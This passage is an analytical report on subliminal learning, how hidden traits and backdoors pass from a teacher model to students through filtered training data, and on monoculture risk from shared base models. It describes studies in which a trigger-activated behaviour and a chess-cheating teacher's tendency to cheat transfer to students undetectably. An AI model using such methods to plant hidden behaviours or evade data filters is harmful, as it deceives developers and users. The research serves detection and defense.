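1. Tell the teacher in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, that it loves cats.
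2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, named the cat 87% of the time. A student trained with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating lists did not make up for having fewer of them. Students with larger adapters learned less of the preference from 10,000 lists seen 40 times than from 25,800 lists seen twice.

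These results answer part of an earlier objection from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which found that transfer was strongest for medium-sized adapters and disappeared with full fine-tuning. That study used the same learning rate for every adapter size, and the peak at medium sizes disappeared when Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each. The effect is therefore not confined to adapters, though a small adapter makes it much easier to produce.

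Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. They trained one Qwen student under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, its teacher's favorite animal, in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual system prompt. This shows that the effect is fragile, as they note, but it also means that a test under one system prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

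Test results also depend on the question asked. Feng and colleagues report that many student models answer "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal in everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests 30 color preferences and finds that training on one teacher's data can also raise the student's preference for related colors. A developer who checked only for the teacher's known trait could miss these other changes.

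### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the idea. Suppose its answer about animals is a, its answer about numbers is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises a to 0.1, so its answer about numbers also rises to 0.1. The student starts with the same weights and is trained only on the teacher's answer about numbers. Gradient descent changes a and b equally until their sum is 0.1, so both end at 0.05. The student now has half of the teacher's preference, although its training data contained nothing about animals.

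The same argument works for a large model. Let θ be the starting weights and θ + εd the teacher's weights, where d is the direction of the change that produced the trait and ε is small. Let J be the matrix of how much each output on the training prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about εJd. If the student also starts at θ and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

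student's step = ηε JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. Taking the dot product with d gives the student's movement in the teacher's direction:

d · (student's step) = ηε |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, imitating the teacher either moves the student toward the trait or leaves the trait unchanged.

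This guarantee holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights. In a student with different starting weights, the answers about numbers might depend on a and b while the answers about animals depend on a third weight, c. Learning to copy the numbers would then not change the student's animal preference. The result also covers only the direction of one small step, not the size of the effect, which ranged from 3% to 87% with the same 25,800 lists.

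In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) find that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, known as a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the teacher's number lists. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the trait. For four of the 16 animals, the vector could not change the original model's stated preference, and the preference also failed to transfer to the student.

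### Teachers from another family

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference between different bases, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The two studies share three authors. Feng and colleagues did find transfer between different bases, but it was weak.

Blank and colleagues' account fits this pattern. They found that OLMo, an American model, became worse at predicting number lists written by a Qwen model with a given preference when it used its own vector for that preference. The two models apparently represent the preference differently, so Qwen's numbers contain little that OLMo could use to learn it.

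Related checkpoints seem to count as the same base. When the researchers repeated the test with the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B, each version's vector helped predict the other's text. So if Alibaba had implanted a behavior in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not in the raw Qwen2.5-7B, a developer who avoided the Instruct checkpoint but fine-tuned the raw model on its answers might still inherit part of the behavior.

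Transfer doesn't always require a shared base. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions instead of number lists, after removing every answer that visibly showed the teacher's preference. Students from several other model families still acquired the preference, although its strength varied widely. It survived 11 defenses that filter or rewrite the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer.

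This is probably not subliminal learning in the strict sense. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces of meaning in the filtered answers, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading the data. A thousand short answers might each look neutral but together favor British words and habits. That slant can affect any student model that understands English, whichever weights it started from. Starting the student from a different base model therefore protects much better against patterns in numbers than against a slight slant in ordinary prose.

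### Skills, cheating and backdoors

A liking for cats is harmless and easy to produce with a one-line instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits pass between models with the same base, and several did:

- They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. Answers from the untrained model left it at 26.6%.
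- They made a teacher cheat in a chess program where cheating is the only way to win. A student trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.
- They trained a teacher to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on 90,000 of its number lists did so for 23.5% of prompts with those names and for none with male names.

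The French experiment is the most relevant to implanted behaviors. The training data contained no names and no French, so searching it could not have found the trigger or the response. The student also answered in French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never been trained on, so it had learned a general rule. Ordinary text from a backdoored teacher would reveal such a rule only if the trigger appeared in it.

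The rate was still low, and the student was trained on more than text, since for every token it was also given the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely choices. A second version that used only the written numbers needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. In another experiment, a student trained on probabilities partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function from unrelated text, but one trained on the text alone learned only the format of the answers.

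Paid APIs often return text with few or no token probabilities, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read all of them. Open weights therefore give developers a richer signal to train on, but that signal can also pass on more of the original model's unwanted traits.

### Defenses

The easiest precaution is to choose a teacher and student from unrelated bases. Where that isn't practical, a developer can change the training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalized the student for predictions that differed from its starting model's. The penalty was strongest during the first of three passes over the data and then faded to zero.

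The tests covered five models with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training on number lists raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and by 0.2 with it. When the data consisted of worked mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the increase from 3.32 points to 0.85. It lowered the students' average gain in mathematics accuracy only from 23.0 points to 22.2, though Llama-3-8B's gain shrank by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the layers were less reliable.

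These results are difficult to reconcile with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties meant to keep a student close to its starting point strengthened transfer. Feng's team penalized changes in the weights in most of its tests, whereas Yanagisawa's team penalized changes in predictions. This difference may not explain the conflicting results, because a penalty on predictions also strengthened transfer in one of Feng's experiments. Until someone compares the methods on the same data, developers should not assume such a penalty is safe without testing the trained student.

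Other defenses require information about the trait they are meant to prevent. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far the student moves in the direction associated with a particular trait. Inoculation prompting adds to the training examples an instruction that produces the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that preventive methods like this require knowing the trait in advance. A developer worried about an undisclosed behavior in Qwen would not know which direction to limit or which instruction to add.

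The early penalty works without that knowledge, but it can protect only against behaviors passed on by the teacher. Because it keeps the student's predictions close to those of its own starting model, it would not remove a behavior that the student's own publisher had implanted.

### DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students

DeepSeek created something close to a natural experiment when it trained four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. The Llama versions did not start from a Chinese publisher's weights, so any of DeepSeek's political refusals that appear in them must have come from the training data.

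Naseh and colleagues gave all six students the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student censored 0.25% of them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student censored 0.15%, and the Qwen students censored between 0.26% and 0.30%. That is about 15 to 30 prompts per model. By this measure, the students inherited almost none of R1's censorship, and their base model made little difference.

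The few refusals look inherited. Most concerned the Tiananmen Square killings. One student identified itself as DeepSeek-R1, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, before refusing to answer. The researchers think some censored samples may have ended up in the training data. There can't have been many, because ten censored samples in about a thousand were enough to make a student censor most questions about Taiwan.

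The result also fits the theory, since R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3 and the students started from other weights. But it is a weak test of subliminal learning, because DeepSeek released no student that started from DeepSeek-V3. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the different starting weights blocked the trait or whether R1's answers about mathematics and code would not have passed it on even to a student built on V3.

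Other evidence makes the near-zero rates less reassuring. Perplexity's test, which used a broader definition of censorship, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama student a much higher censorship score. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* cites another study that found much more censorship in the Qwen students, using topics from China Digital Times, an archive of censored Chinese articles. Naseh's team drew its topics from the same archive, so the gap is more likely to come from what each study counted as censorship than from the choice of topics.

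Refusals by the Llama students are also ambiguous because they could come from Meta's training instead of DeepSeek's. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 itself refuses political prompts that show little sign of malicious intent. Naseh and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping prompts that an earlier Llama model had flagged as unsafe, which makes their low rates more informative than a raw count of refusals.

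In English, the student models probably inherited hardly any of DeepSeek's flat refusals and stock answers, but they may have inherited a subtler slant. The researchers report no test of the students in Chinese, which would add the most evidence because R1 censored 99.57% of the same prompts after they were translated into Chinese.

### Chinese-generated data in Western models

The usual counts of reliance leave out training data. Lambert and Brand, for example, count Ai2's OLMo and NVIDIA's Nemotron as American and Hugging Face's SmolLM as European, whatever their training data. If a Western laboratory trained its own weights largely on text generated by Qwen, the resulting model would still count as fully Western. That is correct for tracking weights, but it does not measure what the model learned from Qwen.

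According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Hugging Face's August 2026 report names Thinking Machines' Inkling, an American model with 952 billion parameters, as an example of large American releases that are built on Chinese models or "leverage artifacts from Chinese labs". That description reveals little about what Inkling may have inherited, because an artifact could be software, a set of weights or a dataset. If Inkling's developers trained it on text from a Chinese model, it could have picked up that model's visible habits, but hidden statistical patterns would matter much less unless the two models shared a base.

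In a clearer case from the same article, the legal AI company Harvey has built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tenet is therefore a derivative in the ordinary sense.

| American base or model | Source of Chinese-generated data | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, in DeepSeek's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter R1 students | About 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning |
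| Llama-3.2-3B, in *Hiding in Plain Sight* | Reasoning on mathematics and general knowledge by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fine-tuning |
| Inkling | Unclear; "artifacts from Chinese labs" could include data | Unclear |

The stage at which model-generated data enters training matters because later training can dilute or overwrite what a model learned earlier. A few thousand answers from Qwen would probably have little effect on the finished model's style if they were mixed into trillions of pretraining tokens, but they could have much more if they made up most of its final fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the effect they studied depended on the share of training data that came from the biased teacher, not on the number of examples.

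A useful record would also list models that graded or selected data. Feng's team tested a method called logit-linear selection, in which a model scores pairs of existing answers but writes none of the training text. The researchers keep the pairs whose preferred answer becomes relatively more likely when the model is told to love owls. A student model trained on those pairs can acquire the preference for owls. If a Western laboratory used Qwen to choose between answers written by people, a record of who wrote the data would not mention Qwen.

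If a model's training data is public, outsiders can search it for visible traces, such as answers in which a model calls itself DeepSeek or Qwen, or stock phrases about Taiwan. Finding none would count against the kind of copying that Naseh's team produced with thirty examples, but it would not rule out patterns like those in the number lists.

### American data in Chinese models

Training data also flows from American models to Chinese ones. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies allege that the firms extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and broke the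 American companies' terms of use. Among other claims, they link Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to Kimi K2. A search up to late November 2026 found no public reply to the advisory from any of the six firms.

Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models, but their dates don't fit that explanation well either. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which American model influenced which Chinese one, though they don't refute its central accusation.

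If the accusation is broadly right, some behaviors that a Western student model acquires from Kimi or Qwen originated in Claude or GPT. Comparing outputs would be a poor way to trace their origin, because the student might resemble both its Chinese teacher and the American model whose outputs the teacher was trained on.

The advisory also recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This would be a deliberate use of training data to make someone else's model worse, though not to implant a behavior in it. If a Chinese firm trained a model on the altered responses, a Western developer who later trained on that model's answers could inherit some of the same flaws.

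## Models of shared failure, and a worked estimate of inheritance

If many products share a base model, one fault in it can affect all of them at once. Researchers call this a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. In computing, the theory of monoculture was first applied to operating systems and later to hiring algorithms, but only part of it applies to implanted behaviors.

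### From operating systems to hiring

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. They assumed that computers running the same system have the same flaws, that networks let attacks spread between them, and that other systems have different flaws. An attack that works on one Windows computer could then bring down most others. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), they proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or government, and claimed this would "moot monoculture risk". Geer said a world running only Linux "would be just as bad". The analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that any popular system attracts attackers, so alternatives would become targets as they grew (*Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*).

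Geer's argument needs some changes to apply to language models. Model weights don't infect other computers, so a fault would not spread the way a worm does. But a backdoor triggered by a date could still make every copy misbehave at once.

Monoculture can also do harm when the shared component works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

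The theorem requires that, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though their combined hires would be better if both used humans. The loss comes from the second hire, because the second firm gets the shared algorithm's second choice, whereas with separate evaluators it would usually get the first choice of an independent ranking.

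The loss can be tiny. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1, and rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from the true order. Suppose also that human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm then gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If both use it, their two hires are together worth 4.47 on average, compared with 4.48 if both use human evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem also requires firms to compete for the same candidates, and two companies that use Qwen to summarize support calls don't.

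Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look instead at the people whom algorithms judge. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, and measure it with a ratio:

H = observed share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.8% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual share is 4%, H is 4 / 0.8 = 5.

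Bommasani and colleagues test the hypothesis that systems with shared components fail the same people more often. Sharing training data generally had this effect but barely changed error rates, so an accuracy test would not have revealed it. Results for shared base models were mixed. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on CLIP, a widely used image model. In tests on text, every system started from the language model RoBERTa. A method that left 99.92% of its weights unchanged produced about as much shared failure as full fine-tuning, which can change them all. The number of unchanged weights is therefore a poor guide to how much behavior two derivatives share.

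*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and warns against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. The analogy fits a backdoor better than it fits hiring, because a backdoor is a single hidden cause present in every exact copy of a model.

### Errors that unrelated models share

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

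A common origin raised this agreement modestly. In the larger set, it was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, though such models don't necessarily share weights. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of a shared base in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They trained two judges, models that choose the better of two answers, from one Qwen model with different random seeds. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But the judges also shared a training method, so the base may not explain the whole difference. When the same model was given two different prompts, its errors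 were less correlated than those of different models on one dataset and more correlated on another.

Other studies also disagree about the effect of model family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them for 17 models that process images and text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds no distinguishable family effect when models estimate rough quantities. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two distinct models with the most similar errors came from different families, Qwen and Google's Gemma.

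Using models from several companies is thus weak protection against ordinary mistakes. Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten open-weight judges with ρ = 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had ρ = 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4.

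The same problem limits voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest correlation, an average of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This result calls for more caution than the others, because some of the correlation would arise even between good forecasters working separately. An event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction.

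Choosing models that behave differently seems to help more than choosing different brands. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used file compression to measure the similarity of 38 models' writing patterns. Shared wrong answers beyond chance were 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. The study is observational, so it doesn't establish that replacing a model with a less similar one would improve a system.

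These correlations can't be used as a survival rate. Llama and Qwen may fail the same exam questions because they were trained on similar text, but that would not give Llama any backdoor Alibaba had put in Qwen. Switching from Qwen to Llama might do little to diversify everyday errors and still remove any backdoor in Qwen's weights.

### The effective number of bases

A simple count of available base models overstates diversity if most developers use one of them. The effective number of bases corrects for this:

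effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one base's share. Ten equally popular bases give an effective number of ten, and a single base gives one. The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses it to track the concentration of Hugging Face downloads.

Lambert and Brand attribute 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 to Qwen and 11% to Meta. The squares of these shares sum to 0.488 (0.476 + 0.012). If many small publishers divide the remaining 20%, the effective number is 1/0.488, or 2.05. If Google has half of the remainder, the effective number is still about two.

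If Qwen instead had 40%, the bottom of its range over the previous months, and Meta and Google had about 10% each, the effective number would be around five.

The effective number also does not show how large the biggest failure could be. A market split evenly between two bases, the most concentrated that Geer's rule would allow, also has an effective number of two. A fault in one of those bases could reach half of the derivatives, while a fault shared by all Qwen models could reach 69%.

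The calculation treats Qwen as one base, which is right only if all its models would share the fault. If ten separately trained checkpoints each had a tenth of Qwen's derivatives, Qwen's term would fall from 0.476 to 0.048 and the effective number would rise to roughly 15. The calculation should therefore group models by publisher when the fault would come from a decision by Alibaba's management, and by checkpoint when it would come from tampering in a single training run.

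### One base or ten

Suppose each base has a 1% chance of containing an implanted behavior. The figure is arbitrary. If everyone uses one base, there is a 1% chance that every product starts from a compromised model. If ten independent bases each have a tenth of the use, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

But the chance that more than half of them are is about one in five billion.

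If one publisher controls several bases, much of this protection disappears. Suppose it controls seven of the ten, close to Qwen's 69%, and implants the behavior in all seven or none. The chance that most use is compromised is again 1%. A less thorough publisher might have a 2% chance of deciding to implant the behavior, and then flip a coin for each of its bases to decide whether to include it. Each base would still have a 1% chance of being compromised.

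| Arrangement | At least one base compromised | More than half of use compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One base | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent bases | 9.6% | About one in five billion |
| Seven of ten bases from one publisher, which implants in all or none | 3.9% | 1% |
| Seven of ten bases from one publisher, with a coin flip for each | 4.9% | 0.13% |

On average, 1% of use is compromised in every row, so diversity helps only if widespread failures are disproportionately bad. If harm grows with the square of the compromised share, ten independent bases cut expected harm by about 90% compared with one. Harm might grow this way in banking, where customers of a failed bank can switch to another only if other banks still work.

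If a company runs all ten models on the same confidential files, one leak may cause most of the damage. Using ten models instead of one would raise its risk of at least one leak from 1% to 9.6%. Diversity across an economy can therefore be useful even if it makes little sense for each firm to use ten base models.

Government pressure could make models from several publishers fail together, as common ownership could for the models of one publisher. For new derivatives, this would add little to the exposure, because Qwen accounts for almost all of the Chinese share. It would matter much more on OpenRouter, where several Chinese publishers share the traffic.

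The equal 1% chances are also unrealistic. A publisher that wanted to reach many victims would gain more from compromising a popular base, much as the virus writers Gartenberg described preferred popular systems. But an honest publisher with a popular base also has more to lose from a scandal, so it isn't obvious whether popularity would raise or lower the probability.

### How many derivatives would inherit a behavior?

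The estimate below is an illustration and not a forecast. It assumes that Alibaba had already implanted a behavior, for which there is no evidence, and asks how often the behavior would appear if someone presented the trigger to a randomly chosen new derivative. The calculation adds up the contributions of the different ways of making derivatives:

inherited share = S × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄)

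S is the share of new derivatives that descend from the compromised model or models. Each w is the fraction of those derivatives made by a given method, and each v is the survival rate for that method. The fractions come from Hugging Face's table of declared Qwen derivatives: 70% adapters, 21% fine-tuned models, 7% quantized copies and about 1% others, presumably merges.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
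|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's share of new derivatives | 40% | 55% | 69% | Lambert and Brand, with the midpoint as the middle value |
| One popular checkpoint's share of Qwen derivatives | 4% | 8% | 16% | Download shares, used as a substitute |
| Survival with adapters | 7% | 70% | 100% | Assumption |
| Survival after fine-tuning | 7% | 37% | 99% | Zhan and colleagues for low and middle, Cui and colleagues for high |
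| Survival after quantization | 0% | 90% | 100% | Tanveer for low, otherwise assumption |
| Survival after merging | 0% | 50% | 100% | Assumption |

No source counts each checkpoint's derivatives on a comparable basis, so the checkpoint shares are rough estimates based on downloads. The low value is just under 4%, the average share for six small Qwen3 models that together had 21% of Qwen's downloads in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. The high value is Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct's share of downloads among the most downloaded Qwen checkpoints. People may fine-tune a model more or less often than its downloads suggest.

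With the middle inputs, the average survival rate is:

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.21 × 0.37 + 0.07 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50 ≈ 0.64

Multiplying by Qwen's 55% share gives 35% for an implant in the whole family. Multiplying again by 8% gives 2.8% for an implant in one popular checkpoint.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival rate | 6% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Inherited share, one popular checkpoint | 0.1% | 2.8% | 11% |
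| Inherited share, whole Qwen family | 2.6% | 35% | 69% |

The survival rates are the most important uncertain inputs. With Qwen's share fixed at 55%, raising all the survival rates from their low to their high values moves the family result from 3.5% to 55%. With the survival rates fixed at their middle values, changing Qwen's share moves the result only from 26% to 44%. More precise counts of Qwen derivatives would therefore not narrow the estimate much.

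Adapters account for most of the uncertainty about survival. Changing their survival rate alone moves the family result from 11% to 47%, while changing the rate for fine-tuned models alone moves it from 32% to 43%. Adapters leave the base weights in place, which is a reason to expect high survival, but Bommasani and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer behavior from the number of unchanged weights. A fairly cheap experiment would help reduce this uncertainty by implanting a harmless behavior in a small Qwen model, attaching a few hundred ordinary adapters and counting how often the behavior appears.

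The scope of the implant matters almost as much. With the middle inputs, the family result is about 12 times the single-checkpoint result.

The estimate weights all derivatives equally, whether they are abandoned experiments or products with a million users. It also leaves out people who run the original checkpoint, for whom the survival rate is 100% because the weights are unchanged. For a model as widely used as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was on OpenRouter, the original could account for more exposure than all of its derivatives combined.

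### More testers, but no automatic repairs

The main argument for a shared base is that more people examine it. Suppose ten teams each have a 20% chance of finding an implant in the model they test, and their chances are independent. If all ten test the same base, there is an 89% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If each tests a different base, an implant in any one of them has only a 20% chance of being found.

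Combining this with the 1% chance of an implant makes a single base look much better. The chance of an undiscovered implant is about 0.1% with one base, compared with a 7.7% chance that at least one of ten bases contains one. The average share of use compromised without anyone knowing also falls, from 0.8% with ten bases to 0.1% with one.

This advantage depends on the testers' ability to find triggers. If each team has a 0.1% chance of success instead of 20%, ten teams together have only a 1% chance, and the shared base gains almost nothing from the extra testing. Teams that use the same detection tool will also tend to miss the same implants. Extra testing is more useful against visible faults, such as political censorship or poor resistance to jailbreaks, than against a secret phrase chosen by a competent publisher.

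A shared base also lets many developers benefit from one repair. If someone publishes a repaired base W′ with the same layout as the old base W, an adapter's owner can attach BA to W′ instead of W. The owner of a full fine-tune can add the difference W′ − W to the fine-tuned weights. Both resulting models need fresh tests, because the adapter or fine-tune was trained on W and may interfere with the repair. For quantized copies, someone has to quantize the repaired model again and check that rounding hasn't undone the repair, as it did for Perplexity's R1 1776.

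A published derivative keeps its old weights until its owner replaces them, even after the base model is repaired, whereas many software projects can get a corrected component through a routine update. Owners who have abandoned a repository probably won't replace the weights, and those who never recorded their base model may not know that the repair concerns them. If the publisher had implanted the behavior deliberately, developers would also have reason to distrust its repair. An outside team could make one, but it would first have to know what the behavior was.

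## Western open-weight models compared as substitutes

A developer who distrusts both a publisher and its repairs needs a different base model. Whether a good one exists depends largely on size, because a 4-billion-parameter model for a phone and a trillion-parameter model for coding agents have different competitors. In late November 2026, Western developers offered close rivals to the Chinese models at some sizes but were far behind at others.

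Some organizations need a substitute even if it is worse. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that several could not use Qwen or other Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. They only need to know which of the remaining models is best. The comparison below is more useful to companies that could use either Chinese or Western models and want to know what they would lose by switching.

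### One index, recently rebuilt

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the score. In one of several demanding tests, a model works on simulated office projects with thousands of source files. The index is mainly in English, and the company measures performance in other languages separately.

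Intelligence Index scores from before and after this autumn are not comparable. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August (Willison, 2026, *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*) but 20 in late November, because the tests had become harder. Unless stated otherwise, the index scores below are for version 5.0.2 and come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* as of 26 November.

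A difference of one point is small but not trivial. In the nearly identical version 5.0.1, a test of 66 command-line tasks counts for 10% of the score, so a model would have to solve about seven more of those tasks to gain one point.

### Above 150 billion parameters

Most models of this size are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires. The table compares three Western models with the best Chinese model of similar total size.

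| Western model | Total parameters (active) | Released | Score | Chinese model of similar size | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines, US) | 594 billion (17 billion) | By late November 2026 | 31 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 552 billion | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, France) | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | Early November 2026 | 26 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi), 1 trillion | 30 |
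| Beam (Reflection, US) | 501 billion (23 billion) | October 2026 | 18 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 552 billion | 32 |

Inkling 2 Small is the strongest candidate for a substitute. It scores one point below both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It has almost the same number of active parameters as the DeepSeek model, and Artificial Analysis lists the two at the same price, $0.18, presumably per million tokens. A company that rents DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by the token could therefore switch without paying more or losing much performance on these tests. It would have fewer hosts to choose from, because Artificial Analysis lists five for Inkling 2 Small and 30 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

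This change is very recent. On 20 November, the twelve leading entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* were all Chinese. Inkling 2 Small was probably too new to be listed, since six days later it scored higher on the Intelligence Index than two of the listed models.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, improved its models quickly. The first Inkling, released in July with 975 billion parameters, scores 12 in Artificial Analysis' *Inkling*, apparently on the rebuilt index, compared with a median of 23 for similar models. Its successor scores 31 with about 60% as many parameters. Both models may carry some Chinese influence, since the first Inkling's final training phase used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other open models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*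 (2026).

Mistral Large 4 scores four points lower than MiMo-V2.6-Pro and costs more, at $0.40 compared with $0.18 on the same price list. Mistral is also the only company listed as hosting it. Others may follow, since the weights came out only in November, but for now customers who don't want to run a trillion-parameter model themselves would have to rely on a single supplier.

Beam, from the start-up Reflection, is further behind. It trails Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by 14 points on the Intelligence Index. At the launch, before GLM-5.3 was released, Reflection said Beam's scores on advanced reasoning tests were comparable to those of GLM-5.2, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026).

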